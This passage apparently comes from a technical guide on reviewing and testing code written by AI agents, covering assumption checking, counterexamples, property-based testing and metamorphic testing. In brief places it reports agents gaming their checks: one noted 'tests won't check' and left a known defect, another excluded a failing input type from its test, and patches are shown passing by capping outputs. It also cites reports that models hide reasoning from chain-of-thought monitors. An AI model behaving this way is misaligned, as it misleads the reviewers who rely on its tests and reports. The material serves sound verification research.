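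Only 21 of these corrections solved the whole task, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the behaviour the agent had fixed. Correcting all the harmful claims in each trajectory at once solved 22 of the 188 failed tasks. The 89.0% is a best case for a reviewer, because the researchers already knew the right repair when they wrote the messages, and a correction also shows the agent where to look. A reviewer has to find the false claim first.

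One harmful claim arose when the agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users in NodeBB, which is forum software. The agent guessed that a tag had to match a reserved one exactly, including capital letters ("Probably exact"). But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The official tests did not cover this case.

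In the failed trajectories, only about one faulty claim in 26 led directly to a defect. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 191 claims would need about 16 hours for a single task, mostly on claims that made no difference. It is quicker to start from the patch and ask what must be true for each change to work. The reviewer can first check the assumptions that would do the most harm if false, then those the agent hedged. Wang and colleagues also recommend looking for remarks such as "tests won't check", which one agent wrote before leaving a known defect in place. Their checking agent refuted 150 of the 182 harmful claims, so a similar tool could shorten the search, but a person would still have to pick out the claims that matter.

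### What visible reasoning leaves out

In the other 61 failed trajectories, the researchers found no faulty claim they could link to a defect. Some agents had reasoned correctly but carried out only part of their plan. Another agent wrote a new file into its patch by hand and miscounted the lines, which cut off the end of the file.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) concludes that it often matches the model's broad line of reasoning but may not match the internal computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6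 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

The trend will probably continue. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down.

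The reviewer should base the list of assumptions on the code and use the model's written reasoning to add to it. The program may depend on an assumption that the reasoning leaves out, and the reviewer can look for formulas, constants and missing cases in the code even if the model wrote down no reasoning. A false statement in incomplete reasoning is still worth following up, because the reviewer can check whether the code relies on it.

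### Recording a rejection so that the error does not return

Suppose the shop has not yet checked its assumptions, and a customer complains. She ordered an item on 1 March, received it on 8 March and returned it on 5 April, and the program refused the refund. The agent, asked to fix this case, raises the limit from 30 to 37 days to allow a week for delivery. The customer gets her refund and the new test passes, but the returns manager rejects the patch because the 30 days should start on delivery. To show the difference, the manager adds a second case:

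| Ordered | Delivered | Returned | Days since order | Days since delivery | Right answer | Original code | 37-day patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 8 March | 5 April | 35 | 28 | Refund | Refuse | Refund |
| 1 March | 3 March | 6 April | 36 | 34 | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |

If the team keeps only the customer's complaint as a test, another agent can later propose the 37-day limit and pass. Adding the second case as a test rules out that patch, but an agent could still pass both tests with a limit of 35 days. The team therefore also needs to record the rule that the 30 days start on the day of delivery.

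In Castle and Rubeck's routine for doing this, the expert corrects each rejected output and explains the correction. The team stores the input, the correct output, the plausible but wrong output and the rule that distinguishes the two outputs. Castle and Rubeck call a case a "counterexample" only if it reveals a missing or mistaken rule in the written policy. An authorised person must approve the counterexample before the agent revises the policy and the code. If the policy already contains the right rule, the agent may repair only the code, so it can't rewrite the policy to justify its patch.

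An approved case justifies only the narrowest general rule that accounts for it. The manager's decision settles when the 30 days start, but not whether the shop refunds the delivery charge. In Castle and Rubeck's synthetic application, which recommends cat breeds, reviewers rejected a draft policy that let a label affect the rankings before any approved case had settled what the label's effect should be.

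The tests should also check how a repair reaches its result. In Castle and Rubeck's example, an agent correcting a record of hours adds a new entry, although the policy requires it to update the existing one. The total is correct, so the repair passes a test of the total, but it fails a second test that compares the type of change with the approved one.

If the expert approves a wrong answer in these records, every later version of the program must repeat it to pass the tests. A stored case also protects only against mistakes similar to the one that prompted it. Waiting for counterexamples is a slow way to learn a policy that somebody already knows. In a separate run, Castle and Rubeck gave the model the complete policy at the start, and its program passed all 21 withheld cases.

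## Testing general properties on generated inputs

A stored test case compares the program's output for one input with the expected answer. A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input, so a computer can check it on thousands of inputs even if nobody knows the right answer for each. For example, a reviewer may not know how much a shop should refund on a particular order, but can be sure that the refund should never be more than the customer paid.

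In property-based testing, someone states such a property, and that person or an agent writes a generator, a short piece of code that produces random valid inputs. A tool runs the program on many of these inputs and checks the property each time. If the property fails, the tool shrinks the input by trying simpler and simpler versions, and reports the simplest one that still fails.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind such a test as

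pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)) for every input x

Here f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property, which may refer to both the input and the output. The test tries only a sample of inputs, so the earlier arithmetic about runs of passes also applies.

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method for Haskell programs. The paper's tool lets programmers write properties as ordinary functions and define their own generators. Most of the studies below use Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, which tries 100 inputs per test by default and automatically shrinks failing inputs.

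### Limits on the circle's radius

The three-point circle program uses the circle through all three points instead of the smallest one that contains them. Someone who can't solve the problem can still put limits on the answer. The radius must be at least half the longest side of the triangle the points form, because the circle has to contain both ends of that side. It is at most the longest side divided by √3, which is the radius for an equilateral triangle. For (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the longest side is 10, so the radius must lie between 5 and about 5.77. The program returns 13, which satisfies the lower limit but breaks the upper one.

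Suppose the generator picks whole-number coordinates between −100 and 100. It might find a failure at (−83,41), (17,36) and (64,29), where the program returns about 755 and the upper limit is about 85. Few people could tell what is wrong from those numbers. Shrinking might reduce the points to (0,0), (0,1) and (1,2), which a reviewer can draw on graph paper. For these points, the program returns 1.58, the upper limit is 1.29 and the right answer is 1.12.

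If the generator made only acute triangles, the test would miss the error under either limit. The radius of the circle through three points is L/(2 sin C), where L is the longest side and C is the largest angle. In an acute triangle, C is at least 60 degrees and less than 90, so the formula gives a value between L/2 and L/√3.

The same formula shows that checking the upper limit misses some wrong answers, because the program's answer exceeds L/√3 only if the largest angle is above 120 degrees. For (0,0), (10,0) and (5,4), the largest angle is about 103 degrees, and the program returns 5.125 instead of 5, which is within both limits.

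The word "smallest" in the request implies a stricter property, that no circle containing the three points may be smaller than the program's answer. To test it, the generator picks any centre, and the distance from there to the farthest of the three points is the radius of a circle containing them all. With (5,0) as the centre, that radius is 5, so the program's answer of 5.125 fails. If the generator always tries the midpoints of the three sides as centres, the test exposes the error for every obtuse triangle.

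Even so, a program that always returned half the longest side would pass all three tests, although its answer is too small for acute triangles. If the program also returned the circle's centre, a test could check that the circle contains all three points. Naziri and colleagues describe the same difficulty in larger programs, where a manual may describe behaviour that the program's output doesn't show.

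### Choosing properties that a wrong program would break

Requests, manuals and textbooks are good places to look for properties. For programs that deal with physical systems, useful properties include conservation laws and limits on what a machine can do. *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Etemadi, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine with two moving cylinders. The machine's description includes a warning that a cylinder will break if it leaves the range from 0 to 2. The paper's tool, ChekProp, turned that warning into a test that runs the controller with many different timings and checks both positions throughout. Across nine small control programs, ChekProp's properties covered 94% of the handwritten ones, and 72% of its properties matched a handwritten one. Even after minor changes, only 47% of the tests ran, though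 ChekProp used a small model from early 2025.

Other properties describe how operations fit together. In a round trip, for instance, decoding an encoded message should return the original. Reviewers can rank the candidates by imagining a believable wrong program and asking whether it would satisfy each one:

| Program and its false belief | Property | Source | Result with the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
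| Circle: it passes through all three points | The radius is at least half the longest side | The word "contains" | Pass |
| | A circle of this radius passes through all three points | The agent's code | Pass |
| | The radius is at most the longest side divided by √3 | A geometry textbook | Fail above 120 degrees |
| | No circle containing the points is smaller | The word "smallest" | Fail for every obtuse triangle |
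| Calendar: every fourth year is a leap year | Turning a date into a day number and back returns the date | General practice | Pass |
| | Any 400 years in a row include 97 leap years | The calendar rule | Fail: 100 |
| Refund: the customer gets back the list price | The refund is never negative | Common sense | Pass |
| | The refund is never more than the customer paid | The returns policy | Fail for discounted items |

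The round-trip test passes because the calendar program makes the same mistake in both directions. Conservation laws have a similar weakness. For example, spectroxide conserved energy but put it in the wrong part of the spectrum. The most powerful properties in the table are facts about the right answer that the faulty program's author did not believe or did not consider.

The property copied from the circle program's code is harmful because a correct program would fail it. The bug-preserving tests that Zhao and colleagues counted have the same problem.

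Weak properties are harder to notice because they are true. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function tested only for whether its output is in order. A function that loses some items would pass, so the test must also check that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

People who know the subject can state properties without writing any test code. *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants either wrote tests by hand or described the properties in plain language for an AI model to translate. Writing descriptions took 273 seconds on average, compared with 626 for writing tests by hand. The descriptions also led to 29 correct tests, slightly more than the 26 written by hand. One failure occurred because a participant typed "click" instead of "long-click", so the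 person who stated the property should also see an example of what the finished test does.

### What the generator leaves out

A generator also reflects assumptions about the world. The shop's refund program counts 30 days from the order, when it should count from delivery. If the generator gives every order same-day delivery, no property can reveal that mistake. If it never creates a discount, the list price always equals the amount paid, and the program passes the strongest refund test in the table. An agent that overlooked delivery dates when it wrote the program may well overlook them again when it writes the generator.

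*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often generators are at fault, using 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. The bugs were chosen because the libraries' own tests missed them and ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger them. Agents had to find them by turning the documentation into property-based tests, and the nine models tested found between 42.1% and 83.4%. In a sample of the misses, 31% occurred because the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that triggered the bug, and another 31% because the generator's range of values was too narrow. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, found 88% of the same bugs.

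An agent often has an innocent reason to discard inputs. The circle program crashes when the three points lie on a line, so an agent might avoid the crash by discarding every nearly flat triangle. But the program's answers are most wrong for those triangles.

Naziri and colleagues found similar gaps in tests of the PostgreSQL database. One test discarded every query that the database rejected, so it could not have detected the database rejecting a valid query. While testing the machine-learning library PyTorch, an agent found and reported a real failure, then excluded that kind of input from its final test. The researchers recommend that agents record what they exclude.

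A reviewer should therefore read the generator before trusting a passing test, checking the range of each value and every condition that discards inputs. It also helps to count the generated inputs of each important kind, such as obtuse triangles or late deliveries. QuickCheck has included functions for this since its early versions.

The agent's instructions also affect how many bugs it finds. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 only to write a test that fails, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39.3% of the bugs overall. When they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, it found about 81%.

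### Bugs in existing libraries

The largest studies of AI-written properties have looked for bugs in established software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. For each module, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran Hypothesis tests, and decided whether each failure was a real bug. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

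Two of the researchers judged 50 reports sampled from the 80% that Claude had scored highest. They considered 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers. They first judged the reports separately and often disagreed, which shows how hard it is to assess a report about an unfamiliar library. Under a stricter scoring guide, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of these were valid.

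One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* is a transcript of the agent finding it. The agent studied a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values can't be negative, and tested whether the function ever returned a negative number. Rounding errors sometimes made it do so, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

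Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, compared property-based tests with ordinary example-based tests. They took 16 short Python problems whose published solutions fail in unusual cases, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 faulty solutions (68.75%), including two that the other missed, so together they caught 13 (81.25%). The sample is very small, but the results suggest keeping existing examples when adding properties. The comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because the researchers had removed tests with wrong properties or wrong expected answers.

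In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues applied Maaz and colleagues' agent beyond Python packages. They ran it with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs in five domains: deep-learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and programs that serve AI models. They filed 180 bug reports. At the time of writing, developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the other 68 were still pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Developers had fixed 23 of the 65 new ones.

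Of the 180 reports, 156 concerned wrong results and 24 concerned crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. One wrong result came from cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Its manual allows a schedule of every second day of the week, counting from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared it with cronie's list of upcoming jobs, which wrongly included one at midnight on a Monday.

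These results show that agents can turn documentation into useful properties. In a sample of 500 tests, Naziri and colleagues traced about 78% of the properties to documentation and 14% to code. But an established program's documentation records what its developers and users have agreed on over many years. In a new program, the same agent may have written both the code and the documentation based on the same false belief.

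### Misunderstandings in new code

Shukla and colleagues tested this difference on 25 applications that coding agents had built from detailed requirements documents. One testing agent first wrote properties from the requirements alone, then read the code to find inputs likely to break them. The other worked from the code alone. Both used Claude Opus 5. A separate copy of the model grouped the failures into 169 candidate bugs without being told which agent had written each test.

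| | From the requirements first | From the code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |
| Share of those involving logic or a sequence of events | 61% | 31% |
| Share of those involving badly formed input | 16% | 49% |

In a photo-sharing application, for example, the requirements stated that following a public account takes effect immediately. The agent that had read the requirements tested this rule with six different histories between two users. The rule failed when one user had asked to follow a private account that later became public, because the request stayed pending forever. The agent that saw only the code found more bugs like the one in a shopping application that treated an empty quantity as an order for one item.

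A bug that both agents found shows why the source of a property matters. In a chat application, members with the right permission could remove anyone who did not outrank them. The code checked this rule in two places, once to decide whether to show the "remove" button and once to carry out the removal, and the two checks gave different results for members of equal rank. The requirements allowed removal at equal rank, so the button's check was wrong. But the agent that had seen only the code proposed changing the removal check to match the button's. That patch would have passed the agent's own test while breaking a check that was correct.

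The study's results are probably better than reviewers can expect from a short request. ViBench, the benchmark that supplied the applications, has unusually thorough requirements, while the shop's one-sentence request would yield few properties. The two agents also had different instructions. When the researchers matched the instructions closely and limited one agent to properties from the requirements, it found fewer bugs than the agent that used only the code. People checked only 25 of the candidate bugs, but agreed that all 25 were real. The researchers classified the bugs by the fault in the code, so the results don't show how many came from a false belief rather than a slip.

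Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied much smaller programs in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. Two Claude models wrote 48 short functions from brief requests, and 30 of the functions were wrong. A model that wrote property-based tests from the same requests, without seeing the code, caught 28 of the 30. It caught 18 when told to write ordinary tests of invalid and unusual inputs, and all 30 when given the full list of rules and writing ordinary tests.

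Most of the errors in that experiment came from missing checks, which let a program accept, for example, a lower limit above the upper one. On eight further tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the researchers found no errors in 45 valid programs, so there was nothing to detect. Their results support writing the rules down, but they don't measure how well properties expose a mistake like the one in the circle program.

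*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used properties to repair programs as well as to judge them. A testing model derived properties from the problem description, discarded any that contradicted the worked examples, and tried 64 inputs per round. When a program violated a property, the testing model sent the coding model that property and the shortest failing input. In one set of runs, 25.3% of the programs' results were initially wrong without any visible failure. Checking the properties exposed about half of these as failures, leaving 12.6% that were wrong but satisfied every property. The coding model then used the failures to raise the share of correct results from 64.4% to 74.5%.

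Properties work here partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. On 100 programming problems, one model wrote correct programs for 63% but verified solutions correctly for 87%. On the hardest third, the figures were 32% and 76%, so checking also became less reliable on harder problems. Using a different model as the tester made little difference.

Repair can also produce a patch that passes the property checks but is still wrong. An agent told that the circle's radius must not exceed the longest side divided by √3 could cap the program's answer at that value. The patched program would then satisfy both the upper and lower limits for every triangle, but it would return 5.77 for (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), where the right answer is 5. A reviewer should keep at least one strong property hidden from the agent and run it only after the repair.

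### Dealing with false alarms

A failed property may mean that the program is wrong, that the property is wrong or that the input was invalid. The share of real bugs among the failures depends heavily on how much sorting has already taken place:

| Study | Failures or reports examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Naziri and colleagues | 30 sampled failures, before final sorting | 9 real |
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 sampled reports, after the agent's own sorting | 28 valid |
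| Maaz and colleagues | 21 reports with full marks | 18 valid |
| Naziri and colleagues | 180 reports filed after an AI model and then people had checked them | 109 confirmed, 3 rejected, 68 unsettled |

The studies used different models and programs, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but they show that a reviewer who receives unsorted failures should expect most of them to be false alarms. Naziri and colleagues read every bug they reported but did not review the failures that the AI model had discarded during sorting, so some real bugs may have been among them.

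Some false alarms come from rules the tester invented. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, 2 of 15 sets of properties rejected a correct program for reading Roman numerals because they required it to refuse "IIII". The task's rules prohibited invalid characters but not that spelling. A clockmaker would probably want the program to accept "IIII", though a historian might prefer "IV".

Others come from the tester's own mistaken domain model. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested the seemingly indisputable property that Easter falls on a Sunday, and reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned another day. The failures occurred when the function used the older Julian calendar. The developers replied that the behaviour was intentional, though they agreed it was confusing.

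To classify a failure, the reviewer checks whether the shrunk input could occur in real use, then looks for the source passage that justifies the property. If the input is valid and the passage supports the property, the program is wrong. If no source settles the matter, the reviewer asks the user or an expert, as with any other unresolved assumption.

Maaz and colleagues reduced false alarms by telling their agent to test only properties explicitly stated in the code. That rule is sensible for a mature library but poor for the circle program. The longest side and √3 appear nowhere in the program's code, so an agent following the rule would never test the upper limit. For new code, the instructions should also allow properties supported by the user's request, a textbook or an expert.

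## Testing how outputs must change when inputs change

Metamorphic testing compares two or more runs of a program, whereas the properties in the previous section mostly concern a single run. The tester takes a source input, changes it in a known way to make a follow-up input, and runs the program on both. A metamorphic relation states how the output must change, or that it must stay the same. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998 to get around the oracle problem, as Terragni recounts in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

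Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, write a relation in a form close to this:

R_i(x, x′) ⇒ R_o(x, x′, f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the program, x is the source input and x′ is the follow-up input. R_i describes how the two inputs are related, and R_o is what must then be true of the outputs. For a program that calculates sines, R_i could be x′ = π − x and R_o could be f(x′) = f(x). A tester can check this for x = 0.7 without knowing the sine of 0.7.

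This makes the method suitable for scientific and legal software, where the right answer to a particular case may be unknown or take a lot of work to find. Testers can also use a single relation to check the outputs for any number of generated inputs. But *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation as a necessary condition, so a program that satisfies it may still be wrong. When a program breaks a valid relation, at least one of the outputs is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

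### Finding relations with an expert

Suppose a program calculates how much heat escapes through a flat outside wall in steady winter weather. Few people could say whether 412 watts is right for a particular wall, but a heating engineer knows how the figure should respond to changes:

| Kind of relation | Question for the expert | Answer for the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | What can we swap or turn round? | Swapping the indoor and outdoor temperatures reverses the flow but leaves its size the same |
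| Scaling | What happens if we double this? | Twice the area loses twice the heat |
| Monotonic change | Which way must the answer move? | Thicker insulation never increases the loss |
| Limiting case | What happens at the extreme? | As the outdoor temperature approaches the indoor one, the loss approaches zero |
| Irrelevant data | What should the program ignore? | Adding another building to the input file changes nothing for this wall |

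The reviewer should then ask the expert for exceptions. Thicker insulation reduces heat loss through a flat wall, but on a thin pipe it also enlarges the outer surface, so the first few millimetres can increase the loss. The test needs to be limited to flat walls, or it will raise false alarms about pipes.

These tests must also state the expected relationship between outputs precisely. US tax law gives blind people a larger deduction, so Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, expect a blind taxpayer to owe no more than an otherwise identical sighted one. The test can't require the blind taxpayer to owe less, because two people with no income both owe nothing. Tests of simulations also need a numerical tolerance, because a correct program that works in discrete steps can break an exact physical law slightly, as Li, Yang and colleagues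 (2026) point out in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*. The tolerance must be loose enough to accept correct programs but tight enough to catch errors.

Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations specific to the system. Code coverage is a poor way to choose them because two relations can run exactly the same lines of code, as *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) illustrates. Planting errors in the program and counting how many each relation detects is more informative. Imagining a believable wrong program also helps, as it does with single-run properties.

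### Relations for the three-point circle

The most obvious relations for the circle program cannot expose the fault. Moving or rotating all three points together must leave the radius unchanged, and doubling every coordinate must double it. The faulty program satisfies these relations because the circle through all three points moves, turns and scales with them, just as the smallest containing circle does.

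The word "contains" in the request suggests a better relation. If the third point moves inside the original triangle, any circle that contained the original three points also contains the new one, so the smallest radius must not increase.

| Source points | Change | Required effect on the radius | Right answers | Faulty program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | Move all points 3 units right | None | 5 → 5 | 13 → 13 | Pass |
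| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | Rotate by 90 degrees | None | 5 → 5 | 13 → 13 | Pass |
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | Double every coordinate | Doubles | 5 → 10 | 13 → 26 | Pass |
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,5) | Move the third point to (5,1) | Must not rise | 5 → 5 | 5 → 13 | Fail |
| (0,0), (6,0), (3,4) | Move the third point to (3,2.5) | Must not rise | 3.125 → 3 | 3.125 → 3.05 | Pass |
| (0,0), (6,0), (3,4) | Move the third point to (3,1) | Must not rise | 3.125 → 3 | 3.125 → 5 | Fail |

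In the first three rows, the program passes even though all its answers are wrong. A relation can expose a misunderstanding of the domain only if the correct and incorrect models predict different changes in the output. If they predict the same change, running more tests of that relation won't reveal the error.

The last two rows show that the size of the change also matters. After the smaller move, the program's answer is already slightly wrong but has not yet risen above the starting value. A tester should therefore try large changes as well as small ones.

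A relation can also be too weak because it allows the output to stay the same. In the shop's refund program, for example, a later delivery date should never turn a refund into a refusal. The program wrongly counts from the order date, so changing the delivery date never changes its output, and it passes. A better test changes only the order date, which should make no difference. This test exposes the error, because for an item delivered on 8 March and returned on 5 April, the program refuses a refund if the customer ordered on 1 March and grants one if she ordered on 7 March.

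### Evidence from scientific and tax software

Li and colleagues measured how much better relations detect errors of the kind they target. They had AI models plant 292 errors in 12 small scientific programs. The errors involved knowledge of the subject, such as using a cruder method for stepping a simulation through time. Relations aimed at the kind of error planted detected 27.5% of the errors on average, and other relations detected 6.1%. The gap was smaller than the threshold the researchers had set for a large effect, and even the targeted relations missed most of the errors.

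The same study supports the earlier advice to plant mistakes about the subject. A standard tool made 1,250 small changes to the 12 programs, and only 15 of the 292 mistakes about the subject (5.14%) matched any of those changes.

Tax software gives an example of strengthening a weak relation. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues describe a program that charges a flat 12% on all income, although the law charges a single person 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the next band. The program charges $2,400 on an income of $20,000 instead of $2,168, but it still satisfies the relation "more income never means less tax".

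The researchers therefore compared how fast the tax rises across three incomes. Under the 2021 rules, the rate for a single person went up from 12% to 22% at $40,525. A correct program adds 12 cents of tax per extra dollar between $35,000 and $40,525, and an average of 17.75 cents between $35,000 and $48,000. The relation requires the second figure to be higher, so a flat-rate program fails because its two figures are equal.

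The researchers saw an AI model apply the highest rate to the whole income instead of only the part above the threshold, and even this relation misses that error. The program would charge $4,200 on $35,000 and $10,560 on $48,000, or about 49 cents per extra dollar. The tax does rise faster, as the relation requires, so the program passes. A test that also limited the increase to 22 cents per extra dollar would catch the error.

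In the experiment, one AI agent generated such tests from the tax rules and reported any violations to another agent, which repaired the code. The researchers then ran each program against a reference program they had written by hand. On the hardest of six tasks, which concerned retirement payments, the worst of ten programs passed the following shares of the tests:

| Model | No relations | Direction of change only | Rates of change |
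|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

These models date from 2024, so newer ones may gain less. Testing and repair with rates of change also increased the text the models processed on this task from about 111,000 tokens to 450,000.

### Relations with a mathematical proof

Some relations can be proved valid, which removes one source of false alarms. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies AI-written optimization models, which turn a question like "how many vans and trucks should we hire to deliver these goods at the lowest cost?" into equations. A separate program called a solver then finds the best plan.

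Optimization theory provides many relations between inputs and outputs. Extra capacity can't make the best plan worse. Making vans extremely expensive must give the same result as forbidding them, if a plan without vans is possible. If two products play the same part in the problem, swapping all their numbers must not change the best total.

Li and Hai tested the relations on 326 correct models and on thousands of copies with planted errors. The relations raised no false alarms on the correct models and detected 56.1% of the main kinds of error, such as a missing limit or a limit written the wrong way round. An earlier method cut a capacity drastically and reported an error if the result barely changed. It wrongly rejected 54.9% of the correct models. Its rule can fail when the resource is plentiful, because cutting it may then have no effect.

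Testing with relations sometimes catches errors that comparing the program's answer with a known correct one would miss. Of 5,545 planted errors that the relations could in principle detect, 1,321 left the answer to the original problem unchanged, so that comparison would not have revealed them. Changing the numbers in the problem and checking whether the relations still held detected 40.4% of these.

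Errors of scale are much harder to find. If a model multiplies the cost of a van by ten, perhaps because of a mistake about units, raising the cost still makes the plan more expensive. Li and Hai prove that such an error can pass every relation that changes one quantity at a time, if the faulty model is the only guide to when each relation applies. Swapping two similar products can expose the error, because the extra factor of ten then applies to a different number. If the model doubles the whole cost calculation, none of their relations will detect it, because the best plan stays the same and only the reported cost is wrong. A circle program that always returned twice the right radius would also satisfy every relation in the circle table, but a single known answer would expose it.

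The proofs also assume that the tester knows what each number in the problem means. When Li and Hai tested models that an AI had written from plain descriptions, an AI also had to label each number as a capacity, a cost or something else. On one benchmark, the relations rejected 155 of 562 models that had given the right answer. About 23% of the rejected models had real defects. The other 77% were false alarms caused by wrong labels, such as an amount per unit labelled as a total requirement.

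Asking another AI to judge the models found more errors than checking the relations did, but raised more false alarms. On a sample of 132 planted errors and 60 correct models, the relations detected 47.7% of the errors and rejected none of the correct models. DeepSeek-V4-flash, judging each model five times and taking a majority vote, detected 93.2% of the errors and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct models. A broken relation also shows which number to investigate, so it makes sense to examine those failures first and the AI's other objections afterwards.

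### Relations proposed by AI models

Finding relations takes an expert's time, and AI models can suggest many candidates. Zheng and colleagues report that in an early study with ChatGPT, a large share of the suggestions were vague, unjustified or wrong. Better instructions and feedback from experts have helped. A method called SVPrompt-MR has the model check its suggestions against knowledge of the field. It produced all 44 relations that experts had identified for a program used in the safety design of heat and water systems, and another 24.

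Xu and colleagues' tool, MR-Coupler, derives relations from code. It looks for pairs of related functions, such as one that encrypts a message and one that decrypts it, and asks an AI model how their results should be related. They tried it on 100 functions from established Java projects. With the best of four models, 83.6% of the generated tests ran and passed on the latest version of the project, compared with 55.4% when the model received no suggested pairs. Two people examined a sample of 100 tests and judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, with the other 3 too specialised for them to judge.

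A correct relation may still reveal few bugs. In a second experiment, MR-Coupler with its best model found 22 of 50 real bugs, all of which human-written metamorphic tests had originally exposed. Only 7.8% of its tests revealed a bug. Many of the missed bugs involved specialised business logic that the model could not work out from the code of a single function. Misunderstandings of the domain are also most likely to go unnoticed in this kind of logic.

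MR-Coupler also uses the existing code to decide which relations to keep. It plants faults in copies of the program and discards relations that fit the original poorly compared with the faulty copies. This filter cut the share of false alarms from 9.4% to 5.5%, but it removed some tests that had revealed real bugs. Without the filter, the tool found 24 of the 50 bugs. If an agent's new program is wrong, the filter could discard the relation that shows the error.

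Li and Hai measured the cost of relying on faulty work more directly. They tested the same planted errors twice, first with a separate, correct statement of the problem to show which relations applied, then with mainly the faulty model's own structure to go by:

| Planted error | Detected with a separate statement | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the highest value instead of the lowest, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
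| "At most" written as "at least", or the reverse | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A limit left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |

When the model leaves out a limit, nothing in its structure shows that the limit should exist, so no relation based on that structure can test for it. The first error was easy to detect only because the tester knew from the problem description whether to seek the highest or lowest value.

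An agent that derives relations from the circle program's own formula could miss the error, or even propose a relation that the faulty program satisfies and a correct one violates. For example, it might propose that lowering the third point from (5,1) towards the line between the other two must increase the radius. As with other tests, the AI should therefore work from the request and outside sources, and an expert should approve each relation.

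### Rewording the request

Metamorphic prompt testing applies the idea to the AI model that writes the code. If two requests mean the same thing, the programs written from them should behave the same way. Wang and Zhu introduced the method in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024) to check code when the correct outputs aren't known. They had GPT-4 write a program, reword the request several times and write a new program from each version. They then ran all the programs on the same 20 or so generated inputs, and reported an error if more than half of the new programs disagreed with the original on at least one input.

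They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. GPT-4's original programs were wrong for 24 of them. With five rewordings, the method detected 18 of the 24 and raised 12 false alarms among the 140 correct programs. When they repeated the same request instead of rewording it, they detected 14. Reporting every disagreement, however small the minority, detected 20 but raised 31 false alarms. GPT-4 is now an old model and the problems are short, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work for current agents working on large programs.

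Some of the false alarms arose because the rewording changed the meaning. One request was to remove from a list every number that occurs more than once, which turns 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 3. The reworded versions asked to remove "duplicate" or "repeating" numbers, which a programmer could easily take to mean keeping one copy of each, giving 1, 2, 3. In practice, such a disagreement can be useful because it reveals an ambiguity that the user should settle.

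Later work rewords requests more deliberately. Zheng and colleagues' MRSQLGen checks AI-written database queries by rewording the request to target particular kinds of mistake and comparing the results. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) uses rewording to help the model write the code, for example by breaking a request into explicit steps.

Wang and Zhu found that the method missed errors mainly when the rewordings were so similar that all the programs were wrong in the same way. One such task was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. An easy mistake with two-digit numbers is to add the two groups and count 11 twice, which gives 19 instead of 18. A model can overlook this overlap however the task is worded.

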